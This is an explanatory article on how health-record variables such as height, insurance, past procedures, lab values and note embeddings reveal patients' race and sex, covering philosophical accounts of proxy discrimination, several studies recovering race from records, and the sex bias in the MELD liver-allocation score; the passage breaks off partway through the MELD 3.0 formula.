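# Social determinants and body measurements as proxies for race and sex in prediction models built on health records

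## What does it mean for a variable to stand in for race or sex?

Hospitals keep a digital file on each patient, called an electronic health record (EHR), which contains diagnoses, measurements, treatments, notes and administrative details such as insurance. Many hospitals train statistical models on these records to predict which patients will die, need a bed, or return within a month of going home. Developers often leave race and sex out of the inputs, partly because of the law and partly because they don't want a patient's care to depend on either. But other entries in the record carry much of the same information. A variable or combination of variables that carries this information is a *proxy* for race or sex.

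A US emergency department might use a model to estimate the chance that the hospital will admit a patient. The model is race-blind and sex-blind, meaning that it receives neither attribute, but it does receive height, type of insurance and past procedures. One patient might be 158 centimetres tall, have Medicaid (the public insurance for people with low incomes) and have had a caesarean section six years ago. The caesarean makes it almost certain that the patient is female, and the height is weaker evidence of the same. Black and Hispanic Americans are more likely than white Americans to have Medicaid, so the patient's insurance is also evidence about race, though much weaker. The model therefore has information about both attributes without a field for either.

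(Whether the model does anything with the information is another matter, and whether any patient is worse off for it is another again.)

### Inputs, labels and scores

A model of this kind is a function that takes in facts about a patient and returns a number between 0 and 1. Developers fit it to past visits. Each visit supplies *inputs* (what the hospital knew at the time) and a *label* (what happened next, in this case whether the hospital admitted the patient). Training adjusts the function until its numbers match the labels as closely as possible. An input that improves the match gets weight, whatever the reason it helps.

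Two measures, AUC and calibration, describe how good the result is. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen admitted patient above a randomly chosen patient whom the hospital sent home. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUC depends only on the ranking, halving every score wouldn't change it. Halving the scores would affect calibration, which is how closely the scores match actual admission rates. If the model is well calibrated, the hospital admits about 30 in every 100 patients with a score of 30%.

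A model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for every group. Suppose it predicts a 20% risk of admission for each of 1,000 patients, half of them men and half women, and the hospital then admits 150 of the men and 50 of the women. The overall admission rate is 20%, as predicted, but the rate is 30% for men and 10% for women, so the model underestimates risk for men and overestimates it for women.

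Researchers also use the AUC to measure how well a model's inputs predict a patient's sex or race. They train a separate classifier to predict the attribute from those inputs and report how well it ranks patients. An AUC near 0.5 means that this classifier does little better than chance, while an AUC near 1 means that the inputs reveal the attribute almost completely even when it is left out of the model.

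### What the race and sex fields measure

Such a classifier learns to match what the hospital recorded, which may not be how the patient identifies. The mismatch can be large for sex. Albert and Delano (2022), in *Sex Trouble*, point out that a single "sex" field in a health record may hold the sex assigned at birth, the legal sex, the gender a hospital uses for billing, or the patient's own gender identity. Before records had a separate field for gender identity, many transgender patients changed the "sex" field to improve their chances of being treated respectfully. The meaning of an "F" at a given hospital can therefore depend on local rules for changing a name, and can change when those rules do.

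Albert and Delano found no machine-learning paper on health records that explained how the hospital collected its sex data or what the field meant. One suicide-risk model included "gender" among its predictors, but the medical centre that supplied the data only began collecting gender identity in the year the paper was published. Even when the field is accurate, it is coarse. Women before and after menopause are both recorded as "F", though their oestrogen levels are quite different. Albert and Delano conclude that sex is "more like 'family history' than it is like 'age.'" They recommend directly recording the information a model needs, for instance with an inventory of each patient's organs.

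It is sensible to record the specific trait that matters to a prediction instead of relying on recorded sex, but that trait can itself be a proxy for sex. A field for "has a uterus" would serve many predictions better than an "F" does, and it would also be one of the strongest proxies for recorded sex that a hospital could add.

Race is a social category, and hospitals code it crudely, often with a handful of options that put a patient born in Vietnam and one born in Pakistan under the same heading. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* notes that the recorded value usually comes from either the patient's own answer or an institution's decision. It adds that officials have historically used characteristics such as ancestry, birthplace and religion to decide which race a person belonged to. Its example is Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian-born US army veteran whose claim to citizenship depended on whether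 he counted as white; the Supreme Court ruled that he didn't. On this view, analysts who try to separate race from its proxies are trying to separate it from some of the things officials used to define it. A more modest lesson for people working with hospital data is that the race field isn't automatically right when a classifier's prediction differs from it.

### A different problem that shares the name

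The word "proxy" can also describe a label that stands in for the outcome of interest. The best-known case is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019), which examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra help with complex illness. The algorithm did not receive race. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's future costs, on the theory that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients got scores that were too low for how ill they were. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had about a quarter more chronic conditions than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that closing the gap would raise the Black share of the patients picked for help from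 17.7% to 46.5%.

Cost was a *label proxy*, meaning that it stood in for medical need, the outcome the developers cared about. If they had deleted the inputs that correlate with race, the algorithm would still have predicted cost instead of need. The remedy was to predict something closer to illness. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats biased labels and proxy inputs as separate defects in a dataset.

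The imaginary admission model's label is whether the hospital admitted the patient, which reflects doctors' decisions and the number of free beds as well as the patient's need. If doctors have been too quick to send home women with chest pain, the model will learn to do the same, and the height and caesarean entries will help it identify the women.

### What it takes to act as a proxy

In lending, "zip code is a proxy for race" describes a correlation in the world, while "the scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" describes how a model works. For proxies among a model's inputs, *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) distinguishes seven relationships among the proxy, the protected attribute and the prediction. They apply to height in the admission model as follows.

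| Relationship | Meaning | What it would look like for height |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The proxy can recreate the attribute | Height separates most men from most women |
| Proxy use | The proxy's value helps to produce the prediction | Editing a patient's height, and nothing else, moves the score |
| Target unused | The model does not use the attribute itself | Recorded sex is not an input |
| Bottom-line impact | Predictions differ between the groups | Men score higher on average |
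| Consequential use | Use of the proxy causes that difference | The gap between men and women shrinks without height |
| Capacity-induced use | The model uses the proxy because it tracks the attribute | Height earns weight only because the hospital admits more men |
| Substitution | The model uses the proxy because it lacks the attribute | Height loses its weight once recorded sex becomes an input |

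A variable's capacity to stand in for race or sex is a matter of degree, and it varies with the population. Tschantz imagines a correlation that is absent in the world at large, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong again in Atlanta. The correlation between insurance and race will likewise vary from one hospital to the next. Capacity also depends on the model's other inputs. The language a family speaks at home is much better evidence of immigration once one knows which country they live in. So an input that seems to reveal little on its own may reveal much more in combination with others, and a model with hundreds of inputs has many possible combinations. Legal scholars and computer scientists call this *redundant encoding*. In an example from *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a system that has no data on skin colour learns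 that people from one postcode tend to default on loans, and then sorts people by skin colour through a seemingly neutral criterion.

Capacity is too broad a definition of a proxy because almost every feature has some. Tschantz worries about "proxy fishing", in which an auditor can accuse nearly any feature of being a proxy. In his example, a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin allele correlates with race, and a model might use it to predict sickle cell anaemia. The test predicts the disease because the allele causes it. However strong the correlation is, it seems odd to call the test a proxy for race in that model, and odder to call its use discrimination.

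A complaint about a model, as opposed to a dataset, therefore requires at least that the model use the proxy. There are several formal ways to measure use, and they can give different results. Tschantz sets no further threshold for "proxy discrimination". In his view, the term fits better when more of the relationships hold and when they hold more strongly. He thinks a rule banning everything that met some weak version of it would forbid nearly all classification.

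### The hard proxy problem

Tschantz mostly leaves aside the moral question of which of these relationships should bother anyone. Gabrielle Johnson, a philosopher at Claremont McKenna College, calls the conceptual version of that question the "hard proxy problem": what makes a feature's tie to a protected group meaningful, when so many features have some tie? The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman disputes Johnson's solution. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025), she sorts the existing answers by the kind of connection they rely on. Height and postcode are good test cases for hospitals because the answers disagree about whether they count as proxies.

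If correlation is enough to make a variable a proxy, then height is a proxy for sex everywhere, and postcode is a proxy for race wherever neighbourhoods are segregated. A sickle cell test would also be a proxy for race, even though its result matters medically in its own right, which is why a stricter definition is desirable.

In 2020, the law professors Prince and Schwarcz offered a stricter test, under which a feature is a proxy when it is useful *because* it tracks the protected group. In their example, a life insurer may not use genetic information, but its algorithm uses membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because it tracks the genes, so it would predict nothing if the model controlled for them.

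Under this test, whether height is a proxy for sex depends on the model. Taller people have larger lungs among both men and women, so height helps predict lung function even apart from sex. In the admission model, height may be predictive only because the hospital admits men and women at different rates, which would make it a proxy for sex. Whether postcode is a proxy depends on how the test is worded. Hellman reads the test as asking whether a feature's predictive power comes *only* from the protected attribute. On that reading postcode is not a proxy, since it also tracks income and wealth, and she counts this against the test. But the passage that Tschantz quotes from Prince and Schwarcz requires only that a feature's usefulness derive "at least in part" from its effect on the group. Postcode could easily meet that requirement, but so could many other features, which brings back some of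 the trouble with correlation.

Under US constitutional law, discrimination depends on intention. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) the Supreme Court upheld a preference for veterans in state jobs, at a time when nearly 98% of veterans were men, because the legislature had not adopted it to exclude women. By that standard neither height nor postcode is a proxy unless a developer chose it to sort patients by sex or race. Developers hardly ever do this, so machine learning would contain almost no proxies, and the standard is little use to a hospital that harms people by accident.

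Johnson's own account is historical. As Hellman reports it, a feature is a proxy when a causal chain "initiated by acts of discrimination directed toward members of those protected classes" explains why a decision-maker's use of it picks out the people it does. Present-day correlation is not required, and Johnson calls the focus on it a red herring. Postcode fits this account well because lenders and governments kept Black families out of some neighbourhoods and concentrated them in others, and where people live still reflects this.

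For a feature to be a proxy on Johnson's account, a history of discrimination has to explain why the feature picks out the people it does. Whether height qualifies depends on which link that history has to explain. In a prediction model, height is linked to sex, and sex is linked to admission. Biology explains the first link, since discrimination did not make men taller than women. But if doctors sent women home too readily, discrimination explains the second, and height sorts patients according to a history of unequal treatment. The historical account also misses the Facebook group, which most people would call a proxy. Hellman notes that people with a genetic disease would seek each other out even in a perfectly just society.

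Her own solution distinguishes two senses of "proxy". The descriptive sense covers all of these connections, and she sees no way to pick one as correct. In the normative sense, calling something a proxy for race means that one should treat a decision based on it as if it were based on race, with the same heavy burden of justification. It takes a further argument to show that a proxy in the descriptive sense is also one in the normative sense. She suspects that Johnson has slid from one sense to the other, because Johnson uses feelings of moral unease to find the cases that her theory should cover.

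The further argument depends on what discrimination is (a matter of the decision-maker's reasons, or of what caused the decision) and why the law protects some traits. Hellman thinks discrimination depends on what caused the decision, so an algorithm can use a proxy without anybody intending it. She thinks race and sex are protected because treating people differently by them is apt to demean. She therefore concludes that a hiring system that marks down graduates of a women's college is using a proxy for sex in the full sense, since the college is so widely known as one for women. Postcode in lending is a less clear case, but it plausibly qualifies because people associate redlining with race. A past caesarean would presumably qualify, like the women's college. Height probably wouldn't, because marking someone down for being short doesn't express much about women.

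This last step applies badly to medicine, and Hellman doesn't defend her theory of protected traits in the paper. A risk score that runs unseen in a hospital's software expresses little to anyone, but a woman it wrongly sends home is still harmed. The distinction itself still holds, and hospital analysts can use "proxy" in the statistical sense, for anything that carries information about race or sex, as long as nobody takes the label to mean that using the variable is wrong.

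### Three questions to keep apart

An analyst can test whether the data reveal race or sex by trying to predict the recorded attribute from the inputs, without looking at the model. Finding out whether the model uses that information requires examining the model itself, because a caesarean in the record reveals a patient's sex even if the model puts no weight on procedures. To find out whether anyone was harmed, the analyst needs to know which patients the hospital sent home who should have stayed, and whether they came more from one group than another.

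A variable can be a proxy for race or sex without its use harming patients. An obstetric model that uses a past caesarean to predict rupture of the womb during labour relies on a near-perfect proxy for sex, and this makes its patients safer. Leaving race out of a model also doesn't guarantee that it will treat patients fairly. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had no race field, but it still selected white patients over sicker Black patients because of the outcome its developers had chosen to predict.

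## How accurately can race and sex be recovered from hospital records?

At about the same time, two large American studies trained classifiers to recover race from the rest of a patient's record. They reached nearly opposite conclusions, though their numerical results were more alike than those conclusions suggest. One, on intensive care patients in Boston, concluded that hospital data reveal race, sex and much else. The other, on millions of family-practice patients, found that more than a thousand extra variables added very little to what a patient's name and address already revealed about race.

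### Intensive care in Boston

Liao and Voldman (2024), in *Learning and diSentangling patient static information from time-series Electronic hEalth Records (STEER)*, used MIMIC-IV, a research database of deidentified records from one Boston hospital. Their data came from 38,766 intensive care stays of one to ten days and included 108 variables that change from hour to hour, covering laboratory results such as creatinine, vital signs such as heart rate, and treatments. They tried to predict each patient's sex, age and race from these variables, and whether the patient had each of 15 illnesses.

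The AUC was 0.857 for sex, 0.876 for age and 0.833 for race. All three were yes-or-no questions. Age meant being over or under 67, and race meant Black or white, because the other groups were too small. For comparison, the same data gave an AUC of 0.923 for kidney disease, which creatinine measures fairly directly. (Vital signs alone carry less, though still a good deal: in *Bias in vital signs?*, a classifier that received nothing else separated Black from white patients with an AUC of 0.74.)

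Liao and Voldman also examined models built for ordinary clinical purposes. They trained nine neural networks, across three designs, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital or to forecast the patient's SOFA score (a 0-to-24 measure of organ failure) a day ahead. None of the networks received any of the 18 facts. A neural network turns its inputs into a prediction through intermediate sets of numbers called hidden layers. A small new classifier trained on those numbers recovered sex, age and race almost as well as a classifier with the raw data.

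The AUCs dropped when they ran the whole pipeline, without retraining, on 126,448 stays selected in the same way from eICU, a database covering intensive care units around the United States.

| Attribute | MIMIC-IV, raw data | MIMIC-IV, hidden layers | eICU, hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.857 | 0.823–0.851 | 0.654–0.729 |
| Age (over or under 67) | 0.876 | 0.845–0.869 | 0.722–0.786 |
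| Race (Black or white) | 0.833 | 0.767–0.810 | 0.709–0.767 |

Accuracy fell most for sex when the models moved from MIMIC-IV to eICU. This is slightly surprising, since one would expect bodily differences between men and women to vary less between hospitals than anything related to race. Part of the drop may be due to the eICU data rather than the move. When Liao and Voldman trained on eICU instead, AUCs across attributes ranged from 0.697 to 0.878 on other eICU patients, lower than the range within MIMIC-IV. They didn't investigate which of the 108 variables the predictions depended on, so it is unclear how much of the MIMIC-IV result came from patients' bodies and how much from the way one Boston hospital tests and treats people.

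The hidden-layer result doesn't show that race affects the predicted risk of death. The hidden layers hold more numbers for each hour than the 108 inputs do, so a network doesn't have to discard information it doesn't need and can retain race without using it.

Another of their experiments has a similar problem. Liao and Voldman added the 18 facts to a network that forecasts SOFA scores, and its average error stayed at about 1.7 points. They took this as support for the view that the hourly data already contain the facts. But the error would also stay the same, whether or not the data revealed the facts, if race, sex and the rest don't help to forecast organ failure a day ahead once the model has the patient's recent measurements.

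### What an AUC of 0.83 amounts to

The share of patients a classifier gets right depends on the size of the group and on where the analyst sets the cut-off, so an AUC of 0.83 does not mean that the classifier is right about 83% of patients.

Suppose that the classifier gives every patient a score, and that the scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for members of the group and one for everyone else. If the centres of the curves are d standard deviations apart, then

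AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.83 corresponds to a d of about 1.35. With the cut-off halfway between the two centres, the classifier flags a share Φ(d/2) of the group (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over the same share of everyone else (its specificity). Here that share is about 0.75.

If 100 of 1,000 patients belong to the group, the classifier flags 75 of those 100 and 225 of the other 900. Only a quarter of the 300 flagged patients belong to the group. With a stricter cut-off that flags just 5% of patients outside the group, nearly half of the flagged patients would be members, but the classifier would find only 38 of the 100.

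The Boston data come close to this case, because Black patients made up about 11% of the Black and white stays. Women, by contrast, accounted for 43% of stays, so on the same assumptions an AUC of 0.857 means that about 72% of the patients flagged as women are women.

So 0.83 is poor for identifying individuals by race. But a prediction model can treat two groups differently without identifying anyone's race. If its risk scores followed the same combination of measurements as the race classifier, the average scores of Black and white patients would be well apart, even though nobody could reliably tell a patient's race from a single score.

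### Guessing race from a name and an address

Lenders and government agencies often need to check for racial disparities in data with no race field, and they have long had a method for it. Its current form is Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, took as their starting point. It estimates the probability that a person belongs to race R from surname S, first name F and neighbourhood G:

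P(R | S, F, G) = P(R | S) · P(F | R) · P(G | R) / Σ P(r | S) · P(F | r) · P(G | r)

The denominator sums over all racial categories r so that the probabilities add up to one. The US census supplies the racial make-up of people with each common surname, and mortgage applications supply the frequency of first names within each race. A census survey supplies the share of each race's population that lives in a given block group, a small census area.

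Cheng and colleagues list the inputs for a Michael Smith in one such block group. The surname alone gives a 71% chance that he is white and a 23% chance that he is Black. "Michael" is more common among white people, so including it moves the estimates to about 82% and 15%. About five in every million white Americans live in this block group, compared with roughly one in every eight million Black Americans and 89 in every million American Indians and Alaska Natives. Multiplying the name-based estimates by these rates and rescaling gives an 87% chance that he is white, an 11% chance that he is American Indian or Alaska Native, and a less than 1% chance that he is Black.

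The formula assumes that first name, surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is often false. It also uses national tables, which undercount some minorities and leave out rarer names.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on about 5.2 million patients with a self-reported race in the American Family Cohort, which holds primary-care records from practices in 47 states. With five racial categories, the formula had a macro-average AUC of 0.861. This is the mean of the AUCs for each group against everyone else, so each group counts equally whatever its size. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, reached 0.912 from the same probabilities, mostly because it could fit curved relationships that the formula does not capture.

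### Adding a thousand more variables

In the textbook argument for redundant encoding, each variable is only slightly related to race and the variables are independent of each other. As the number of variables grows, a classifier's ability to infer race approaches certainty.

By the same bell-curve arithmetic, a hundred independent variables that each give an AUC of 0.55 alone, barely better than guessing, would together give 0.90, and a thousand would give more than 0.999. If hospital data behaved like this, leaving race out of a large model would accomplish nothing.

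Cheng and colleagues assembled 1,232 variables to predict race. They began with 21 from the name-and-address probabilities, then added demographic details (age, gender, marital status, state), smoking and language, insurance and visit counts, allergies and vital signs, and finally diagnoses and procedures. They chose the 1,000 diagnosis codes partly because earlier research linked them to race and partly because they correlated with race in the training data, which ought to have favoured the medical variables.

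Using all the data instead of only names and addresses made little difference. With six racial categories, the macro AUC rose from 0.893 to 0.907, and the macro AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, rose from 0.585 to 0.621. Precision is the share of flagged patients who belong to the group, and recall is the share of the group that the classifier flags. False alarms like those in the worked example therefore lower the AUPRC, but they have little effect on the AUC when a group is small. A classifier that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the group's share of the patients.

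The table below shows each group's results, first with names and addresses only, then with all 1,232 variables. Recall is the share of a group's members to whom the classifier gave a probability above one half of belonging to that group.

| Group | Share of patients | AUC | AUPRC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 75.5% | 0.917 → 0.930 | 0.964 → 0.970 | 96% → 97% |
| Hispanic | 12.6% | 0.954 → 0.962 | 0.853 → 0.891 | 84% → 83% |
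| Black | 9.0% | 0.917 → 0.931 | 0.629 → 0.681 | 40% → 44% |
| Asian | 2.2% | 0.956 → 0.964 | 0.785 → 0.806 | 72% → 73% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 0.5% | 0.832 → 0.839 | 0.124 → 0.198 | 4% → 7% |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 0.2% | 0.783 → 0.817 | 0.152 → 0.182 | 7% → 7% |

The row for American Indian and Alaska Native patients shows most clearly why AUC alone is not enough. The AUC of 0.839 is close to the Boston result, yet the classifier found about 7 in every 100 of these patients. The extra variables helped this group more than any other, roughly doubling its recall, and most of that gain came from insurance, visit counts, allergies and vital signs.

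Cheng and colleagues infer that the variables overlap heavily, whereas the textbook argument assumes that each is an independent clue. They also point out that if race is hard to infer from a record, a race-blind model is less likely to be using it indirectly, but an auditor with no race field will also find it harder to tell whether the model treats groups differently.

### When the model has no names or addresses

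Hospital models that predict mortality or admission rarely receive a patient's name, and often don't receive the address either, so the relevant measure is how accurately medical data predict race and sex without a name, rather than how much they improve predictions based on one.

In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues trained five random forests without the name-and-address probabilities, starting with the demographic variables and adding the other sets one at a time. Performance rose with every addition but never reached the level of names and addresses alone. The appendix shows these results in a chart, without exact numbers. The main text stresses that a significant amount of uncertainty about race remains, while the discussion describes the larger variable sets as "approaching" the performance of names and addresses.

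Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky (2018) trained a neural network on demographic details and diagnosis codes from the anonymised records of about 1.5 million patients in Chicago and New York, and reported an AUC of 0.833 across four racial categories. Cheng and colleagues, who cite this study, consider the result comparable to the 0.861 that the standard name-and-address formula achieved on their own patients. The comparison is rough because the populations and categories differ, but it suggests that removing names and addresses from a dataset weakens the information about race while leaving much of it intact.

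### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The more sceptical study, by Cheng and colleagues, had the better classifier. It separated Black patients from everyone else with an AUC of 0.917 using names and addresses alone, while Liao and Voldman's classifier separated Black from white patients in the Boston data with an AUC of 0.833. The studies differ most in their baselines. Liao and Voldman compared their classifier with guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5, far below 0.833. Cheng and colleagues asked how much medical data add to an already strong predictor, and whether the total comes anywhere near certainty. A dataset can therefore carry a lot of information compared with guessing but add very little to a strong predictor.

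How accurately race can be recovered also depends on the number of categories. By restricting race to Black and white, Liao and Voldman left out nearly a quarter of the stays in their cohort, including those of all Hispanic and Asian patients and of everyone whose race the hospital recorded as "other" or unknown. A classifier for a real hospital population would have to assign those patients a category too. Using six categories adds very small groups, for which AUPRC is low even when AUC looks respectable, and Cheng and colleagues emphasise AUPRC.

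The settings also differ. Intensive care produces dense hourly measurements, including blood tests, whereas Cheng and colleagues had no laboratory results and condensed up to twelve years of each patient's vital signs into weighted averages. Their patients came from all over the country, while Liao and Voldman's came from a single hospital, where a classifier can also learn local practices that happen to differ by race. The drop on eICU fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

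The Boston figures are probably the better guide for a hospital building its own model without names or addresses, though they describe the easiest version of the race prediction task. They also give the only direct estimate for sex, because Cheng and colleagues used recorded gender as an input instead of predicting it.

### Clinical text

Hospitals have begun to use language models to summarise patients' notes. These systems can leave behind *vectors*, lists of numbers that represent a document and that other software can search or monitor. A hospital may restrict access to the notes but let more people handle the vectors. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a patient's recorded race can be predicted from such vectors. They passed discharge notes from the same Boston hospital through Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and trained classifiers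 on the resulting vectors. The test set had equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and "other" patients, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

Liu and colleagues' accuracy in predicting race depended on which of the language model's vectors they used. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and computes a vector for each. The final token's vector gave an accuracy of about 23%, only just above chance. The average of all the tokens' vectors gave about 32%, perhaps because it combines clues to race that are scattered through a note. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model to hide race in the final token's vector, the averaged vector still predicted race about as well as before.

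Even 32% is weak compared with Liao and Voldman's result. Liu and colleagues also trained a classifier on the words of clinicians' hospital-course summaries. It was right 33% of the time, which corresponded to an AUC of about 0.66, so the averaged vectors probably carry a similar amount of information about race. Liu and colleagues had a harder task, with five groups to tell apart, and they had cut the notes short, usually before the laboratory and imaging sections. Fuller text can reveal more. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of patients in Boston and New York in which models distinguished Black from white patients by their clinical notes with an AUC of up to 0.83.

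For recorded gender, by contrast, the averaged vectors gave an accuracy of 99.7% and the final-token vector 77%, in a sample split evenly between men and women. This is probably because the people who compiled the dataset had kept notes with a section headed "Sex". A model that receives such notes has access to the patient's sex even if no separate field records it.

### Filling in a missing race field

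Some researchers deliberately recover race because the field is so often empty. Li, Mosaddegh and colleagues (2026), in *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study*, used the records of 5,309 children treated for staphylococcal infections at two Atlanta hospitals. Race was missing for 3.7% of the children and ethnicity (Hispanic or not) for 30.3%. The researchers tried to predict both from each child's age, gender and insurance, and from statistics on the child's census tract, such as racial make-up, income and house prices. They did not use names or medical information.

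The best method classified race as Black, white or "other" correctly for 84% of the children in the test set. Logistic regression did about as well as the more complex methods. A model given a patient's census tract and insurance type, but not their name, may therefore still have much of the information needed to distinguish Black from white patients, at least in a city like Atlanta.

The classifiers again performed poorly on the small groups. The best accuracy for ethnicity was 91%, but the classifiers identified only 16% to 33% of the Hispanic children, depending on the method, and between 0 and 10% of children of "other" race. High overall accuracy came mainly from classifying the larger groups correctly.

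Li and colleagues could check their predictions only on children whose race and ethnicity the hospital had recorded. Children with no recorded ethnicity lived in neighbourhoods that were on average 57% Black, compared with 35% for the others, and more of them had public insurance. As with every result of this kind, accuracy measured on complete records may not hold for patients whose race or ethnicity is unknown.

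## Why do height and other body measurements reveal sex?

Liao and Voldman's classifier used laboratory results, vital signs and treatments to tell male from female patients with an AUC of 0.857. Height alone gives a higher AUC in the general population.

The AUC for height is the chance that a randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman. Men's and women's heights each follow something close to a bell curve, so the difference between two such people is also normally distributed. Its mean is the gap between the average heights (μ), and its variance is the sum of the two variances (σ²). This gives

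AUC = Φ((μ_men − μ_women) / √(σ²_men + σ²_women))

In the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, whose staff measure people's height instead of asking for it, men average about 175 cm and women about 161 cm, with a standard deviation of a little over 7 cm for each sex. If heights are normally distributed within each sex, height alone would distinguish men from women with an AUC of 0.92 for standard deviations of 7 cm, or 0.91 for 7.5 cm.

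Under the same assumptions, each extra centimetre multiplies the odds that a patient is a man by about 1.33. In a hospital that treats equal numbers of men and women, the odds are about 17 to 1 that a patient 158 cm tall is a woman. A height of 168 cm, halfway between the two averages, gives no evidence of a patient's sex.

### What other measurements add

*GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* (Rodríguez-Perálvarez, de la Rosa and colleagues, 2024) describes 6,071 people on the Spanish waiting list for a liver, 1,374 of them women. The AUCs in the last column are calculated from the paper's averages and standard deviations.

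| Measurement | Men | Women | AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height (cm) | 171.1 ± 7.0 | 159.4 ± 7.1 | 0.88 |
| Weight (kg) | 81.5 ± 14.7 | 66.9 ± 14.2 | 0.76 |
| Body mass index (kg/m²) | 27.9 ± 4.7 | 26.4 ± 5.5 | 0.58 |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 0.96 ± 0.47 | 0.84 ± 0.54 | 0.57 |

Weight alone helps predict sex, but height already provides much of the same information. Adding weight to height raises the AUC only from 0.88 to about 0.89.

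Blood tests add more information about sex, at least in healthy people. Men have more haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, because testosterone stimulates red blood cell production and because menstruation lowers women's iron. Men also have more creatinine, a waste product of muscle, because they have more muscle on average. Laboratories commonly treat 13.5 to 17.5 g/dL of haemoglobin as normal for men and 12.0 to 15.5 as normal for women. Each range covers the middle 95% of healthy people, or about four standard deviations, which implies an AUC of about 0.90 for distinguishing men from women by haemoglobin alone. For creatinine, typical ranges of 0.7 to 1.3 mg/dL for men and 0.6 to 1.1 for women imply an AUC of about 0.77.

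If these measurements are unrelated to each other within each sex, height and haemoglobin together give an AUC of about 0.97, and creatinine takes it to 0.98. Sick people are harder to tell apart. Anaemia lowers haemoglobin in both sexes, and kidney disease can raise a patient's creatinine far above any normal difference between men and women, which is why the Spanish figure for creatinine is only 0.57. (The formula fits creatinine badly, since a few patients have very high values, but the medians from a German waiting list give much the same answer.)

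### When height matters for its own sake

Lung size depends on height, and hardly at all on how much fat a person carries. Doctors who put a patient on a ventilator therefore set the volume of each breath by *predicted body weight*, which ignores actual weight:

- Men: 50 + 0.91 × (height in cm − 152.4) kg
- Women: 45.5 + 0.91 × (height in cm − 152.4) kg

A common ventilator setting for injured lungs is 6 mL of air per kilogram. In a trial published in 2000 by the ARDS Network, a group of American hospitals, 31% of patients on this setting died, compared with 40% of those on 12 mL.

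The formula for predicted body weight, which is used to set ventilator volumes, gives about 71 kg for a man of average height and 53 kg for a woman of average height. Sex itself accounts for 4.5 kg of the difference, and height accounts for the rest. If a hospital used the average woman's volume for all women, a woman 150 cm tall would get 23% too much air with each breath. If it used a single formula halfway between the men's and women's formulas, still based on height, the volume for people of average height would be off by only 3% or 4%. Height is a strong proxy for sex, but a model that predicts harm from ventilation needs height anyway, and sex would be a poor substitute for it.

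### A sex-blind score that disadvantaged women

In 2002 the United States began to rank people waiting for a liver by the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), a score that estimates the risk of death within 90 days. Kalluru, Onteddu and colleagues (2026), in *From MASLD to MELD 3.0*, give the formula as

MELD = 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 ln(INR) + 6.43

Bilirubin is a pigment that builds up when the liver fails, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. Creatinine is included as a measure of kidney function because the kidneys remove it from the blood. The score treats any creatinine below 1.0 as 1.0 and any above 4.0 as 4.0. A 2016 version, MELD-Na, added sodium. Neither version included sex.

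A woman with less muscle than a man produces less creatinine, so when their kidneys work equally badly, her level is lower and she gets fewer MELD points. In *Revising the MELD Score to Address Sex-Bias in Liver Transplant Prioritization*, Walter Costa, Gärtner and colleagues (2023) estimated the difference using the records of 1,759 patients at a transplant centre in Leipzig, replacing each woman's creatinine with that of a man of the same age and kidney function. Over most of the range, the kidney equation they used makes the man's creatinine about 27% higher, which is worth 9.57 × ln(1.27), or 2.3 points. Women with very low creatinine lose no points, because the score counts both their value and the man's as 1.0.

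They report a median gain of 2.2 points in the results section but 1.6 in the abstract. They also report gains of up to 5.4 points, which is puzzling because a 27% change in creatinine can't add that many points in the formula. *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues, 2026) cites an American estimate of up to 2.4 points.

A two-point difference in MELD score can determine whether a patient gets a liver. The median score at transplant in Germany is around 20, and 72 of the Leipzig women who scored below 20 would have reached 20 with a man's creatinine. They were 31% of the women who had scored between 15 and 20. In the United States, women were 9% less likely than men to get a transplant before MELD was introduced and 14% less likely afterwards, according to figures cited in *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents*.

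Creatinine is a weak proxy for sex among these patients, with an AUC of 0.57. The harm came from MELD leaving out sex, not from MELD detecting it. A creatinine of 1.5 indicates worse kidney function in a woman than in a man, and the formula couldn't adjust for the difference. Checking only how well creatinine predicts sex would have raised little concern.

*Proposing a Sex-Adjusted Sodium-Adjusted MELD Score for Liver Transplant Allocation*, which used data from two American health-record systems, found sex differences in all four laboratory values in MELD-Na, not only creatinine. The differences were small, but together they put women at a disadvantage.

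### Adding sex, or replacing creatinine

In July 2023 the United States adopted MELD 3.0. Its formula is

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 (137 − sodium) − 0.24 (137 − sodium) ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 ln(INR) + 11.14 ln(creatinine) + 1.85 (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 (3.5 − albumin) ln(creatinine) + 6

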